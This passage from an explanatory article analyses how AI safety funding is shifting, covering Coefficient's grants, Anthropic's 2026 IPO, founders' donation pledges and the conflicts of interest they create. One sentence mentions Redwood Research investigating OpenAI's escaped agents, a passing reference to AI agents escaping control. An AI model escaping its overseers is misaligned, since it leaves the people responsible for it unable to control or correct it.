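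Other donors replaced some of the money. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund continued to support Lightcone, which also asked the public for donations at the end of 2024. In 2025 Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund began offering grants for research on AI consciousness. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the director of Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

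Tallinn's fund also works differently from Coefficient. According to Alexander, who has done this work himself, it temporarily hires people who know the community to study applicants for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars. Muehlhauser doubts that grantmakers with more time and information would always make the same choices. A second funder with different methods gives a rejected group another place to apply, but Tallinn's fund can support only so many groups because it gives tens of millions of dollars a year.

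Open Philanthropy looked for more donors too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Open Philanthropy changed its name partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. It now runs funds for particular causes, open to anyone giving more than $250,000 a year.

### Criticism and the rival explanations

Critics can easily claim credit for any funding change that followed their criticism. The fairest way to test that claim is to consider other likely causes and what the funders said at the time.

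| Change | Criticism that might explain it | Other likely causes | Reason the funder gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy pauses most new longtermist commitments, November 2022 | None about competition | FTX's collapse; falling share prices | Both of these causes |
| Good Ventures leaves some areas, 2024 | Ridicule of unusual causes | Limited attention | Limited attention and exposure to attack |
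| Technical safety grants more than triple, 2025 | Safety research lags behind AI capabilities | Shorter timelines; more money | None in the announcement |
| Coefficient puts more effort into starting organizations, 2026 | Companies lack outside checks | Shorter timelines; few suitable applications | Shorter timelines and gaps that applicants had not filled |

The collapse of FTX almost completely explains the first change, in which funders cut back, so the arguments about racing are not needed to account for it. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed about $160 million in grants and investments within months of starting. Organizations that had planned around this money needed another donor just when falling share prices had reduced Open Philanthropy's assets.

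"Timelines" are people's estimates of how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster on everything, while critics mostly called for moving money from one purpose to another. The growth since 2024 looks more like faster spending. It was also affordable, since Forbes India estimated Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about another $10 billion, which makes $1 billion a year roughly 5 percent of the total. The couple have had trouble giving their money away as fast as it grows.

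The content of the grants may be more informative than their size. The projects Muehlhauser wants someone to start include a trustworthy scorecard of AI companies, more specialized outside auditors, and technology for verifying agreements. Verification would help companies or countries trust one another's promises to slow down, so this list addresses both the competitive and the institutional criticism. Tuna told Forbes India that AI companies were under "immense competitive pressure" and that managing the risks required coordination across companies and countries. The published case for the 2017 OpenAI grant contained nothing similar.

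The funders have therefore moved toward their critics' position on competition, but that does not prove that the critics persuaded them. By 2025 companies were visibly racing and OpenAI's board had already failed when tested, so the funders could have drawn the same conclusion from events. Muehlhauser himself attributes the change to shorter timelines. One commenter on his post said that the OpenAI grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and suggested that Coefficient reflect publicly on what went wrong. Such a review would make a funder's reasons much easier to trace.

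### Too few people to give the money away

Funders most often cite staff capacity as the explanation. Muehlhauser says a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

Some readers were not persuaded. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 on funding it, or 28 for each grantmaker. Since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, he thought 50 should be enough. A Coefficient employee replied that grantmakers also spend time bringing new people into the field, which the ratio leaves out. Another reader asked why Coefficient did not investigate each grant less thoroughly. Hazell, who now works for another funder, answered that AI safety funders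 already seemed to be doing so.

A staff shortage can explain why an organization with $1 billion leaves a small advocacy group waiting, but not which groups it considers first. Staff preferences now have more influence because Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals so that its staff could identify gaps themselves and recruit founders to fill them. That makes their need for colleagues from outside their own profession even greater. Coefficient could reduce both its staff shortage and the imbalance Green-Lowe described by hiring former campaigners and legislative staff.

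### Safety money in Anthropic shares

The next wave of money gives the funders themselves a competitive incentive. Moskovitz and Tuna were the first to face this problem, through their 2021 investment in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved the stake, which Forbes India valued at about $500 million that November, to a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to use any large return for philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

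The transfer reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the couple can no longer profit personally while their philanthropy still gains if Anthropic does well. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. If the vehicle kept the stake, it has probably grown to around $2 billion or more, before dilution from new shares. Only a sale would have ended the connection, and selling in early 2025 would have cost charity a lot of money.

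Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after offering its shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, which later rose to $93.5 billion when the banks bought additional shares. Very little of this went to future donors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the initial offering were new, so the company received the proceeds from those. The owners of the other 24 million shares received about $2 billion.

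Dario Amodei was one of the sellers, though reports disagree about when he sold. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) says he sold 3.37 million shares, for over $280 million, the day after trading began. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* says he and Daniela Amodei each sold that many shares in the offering itself, at $83 each. The second account fits the reported proceeds better, because 3.37 million shares would have brought about $280 million at that price but about $327 million at the first day's closing price. Either way, selling shares is only a step toward giving the money away.

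### What donors have promised and what they have given

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their equity. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The table shows the status of each source of money as of early December.

| Source | Size | Status |
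|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' AI grants | About $1 billion in 2026 | Coefficient expected to make these grants during the year |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | About $500 million in November 2025 | Held by a nonprofit vehicle |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offering price | A promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the offering price | A promise by the company, which owns the fund |
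| Employees' gifts and matching shares | Perhaps 7 or 8 percent of the company, by subtraction | Partly given, but many employees cannot yet give most of their shares |

The last estimate follows from The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, which says that these programs together will dedicate roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that about half the staff take part in donation matching. For early employees, the company added three shares for every one they gave. Some of the money goes into donor-advised funds, where donors cannot take it back but can wait years before recommending that a working charity receive it.

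The Associated Press says many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The growth in AI safety grants up to 2026 therefore came overwhelmingly from older fortunes, despite critics' claims about Anthropic's influence on those grants.

The Public Benefit Fund may do little for independent safety work. Anthropic says its safety research will mostly stay inside the company, and its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers displaced by AI. Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company, which it owns outright, so that it could give in different ways. Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would run the fund. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but this does not affect its $40 million for Public First, which came from elsewhere.

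The fund also has an unusually strong interest in Anthropic's growth. The board may give it another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If the board does so after the first such rise, the fund's stake will grow from 5 to 7 percent, and its holding will be worth 110 percent more than at the baseline, compared with a 50 percent gain for ordinary shareholders.

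### Whether the money compromises judgment

This can affect what donors fund even if they aren't greedy. Suppose a proposed law would slow AI development and cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent. At the offering price, the founders' pledge would lose $11 billion, about 11 times what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026. A founder who wants to cure malaria would therefore have an altruistic reason to oppose the law. Donors can more easily believe that protecting the share price is right when better causes depend on the shares.

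Holly Elmore accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization, PauseAI US, to serve Anthropic's interests. According to Transformer, PauseAI US, MIRI and a group called Evitable are unlikely to receive much money from the sale of Anthropic shares. A refusal is weak evidence of bias, because a funder may sincerely think that protests do not work. But an outsider cannot tell whether the funder holds that view sincerely or because it is convenient, and the funder cannot always tell either.

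Outside reviewers face the same difficulty if Anthropic's employees become their donors, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The article's main example is Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's escaped agents and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The example does not quite fit, because Redwood was investigating a rival of Anthropic, and funding tied to Anthropic's share price would give it no reason to be lenient toward OpenAI. An equally thorough investigation of Anthropic would be a better test.

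Many of those who write about the conflict of interest have it themselves. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer and 80,000 Hours, and both disclose this. Disclosure lets readers be skeptical, but it does not create a large source of funding without ties to AI.

The strongest argument for accepting the donations is that few others will pay for the work. 80,000 Hours points out that philanthropy paid for METR's measurements of AI capabilities and for many of the fellowships that trained staff for government safety institutes. Companies have little reason to hire their own critics. Governments, notably Britain's, fund some of the work, but they have offered far less than donors may soon give. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI are both public. If 5 percent of that went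 to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, twice Coefficient's AI budget for 2026.

Refusing money from donors who hold Anthropic shares would not make the AI safety field independent of AI companies. Good Ventures' fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which builds frontier models. Even a university endowment that owns index funds will soon hold some Anthropic shares. But an endowment with 2 percent of its assets in Anthropic is far less exposed to the company than a donor with 90 percent, and donors can narrow that gap by selling shares once they are allowed to. They can also let people with no stake in the company choose the grants, or promise several years of support in advance so that a reviewer does not have to please them every year.

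### What a crash would do

Depending on share prices is risky even if every donor has perfect judgment. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December. At those prices, the value of the founders' pledge rose from about $100 billion to $165 billion in eight days, although the dangers of AI had not changed by a comparable amount.

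Some dependence on AI shares could be useful to safety groups, because the shares should rise if AI advances quickly, giving donors more money when safety work is most urgent. Donors will have less if AI disappoints, but the work will also be less urgent. This hedge works only when share prices follow the level of danger, and they can move for other reasons. Anthropic's shares fell in November 2026 during a wider sell-off in technology shares, while rising interest rates threatened to make computing infrastructure more expensive. They would also fall if a more reckless company overtook Anthropic, and safety groups would then lose money as the danger grew.

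Dependence on donors who hold shares in AI companies is worst for groups that want to slow AI down, because their success would probably reduce the value of those shares. A research group could prepare for such a fall by keeping a year or two of expenses in cash. A campaign for a long pause would have to raise the money it needs before it wins, or find donors whose wealth comes from outside AI.

A crash would still be less damaging than FTX's collapse, because groups would lose future income but keep what they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, a researcher who gives to effective altruist causes, told Transformer that, unlike FTX's grants, past donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be clawed back.

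On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". His statement made no exception for a close competitor, although the company's scaling policy does. Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object to a long delay, and many of the people who might otherwise push for one will be waiting to donate shares that a delay would make less valuable. The first good evidence of how they handle this conflict should come after spring 2027, when employees can choose whether to fund groups that want Anthropic to stop.
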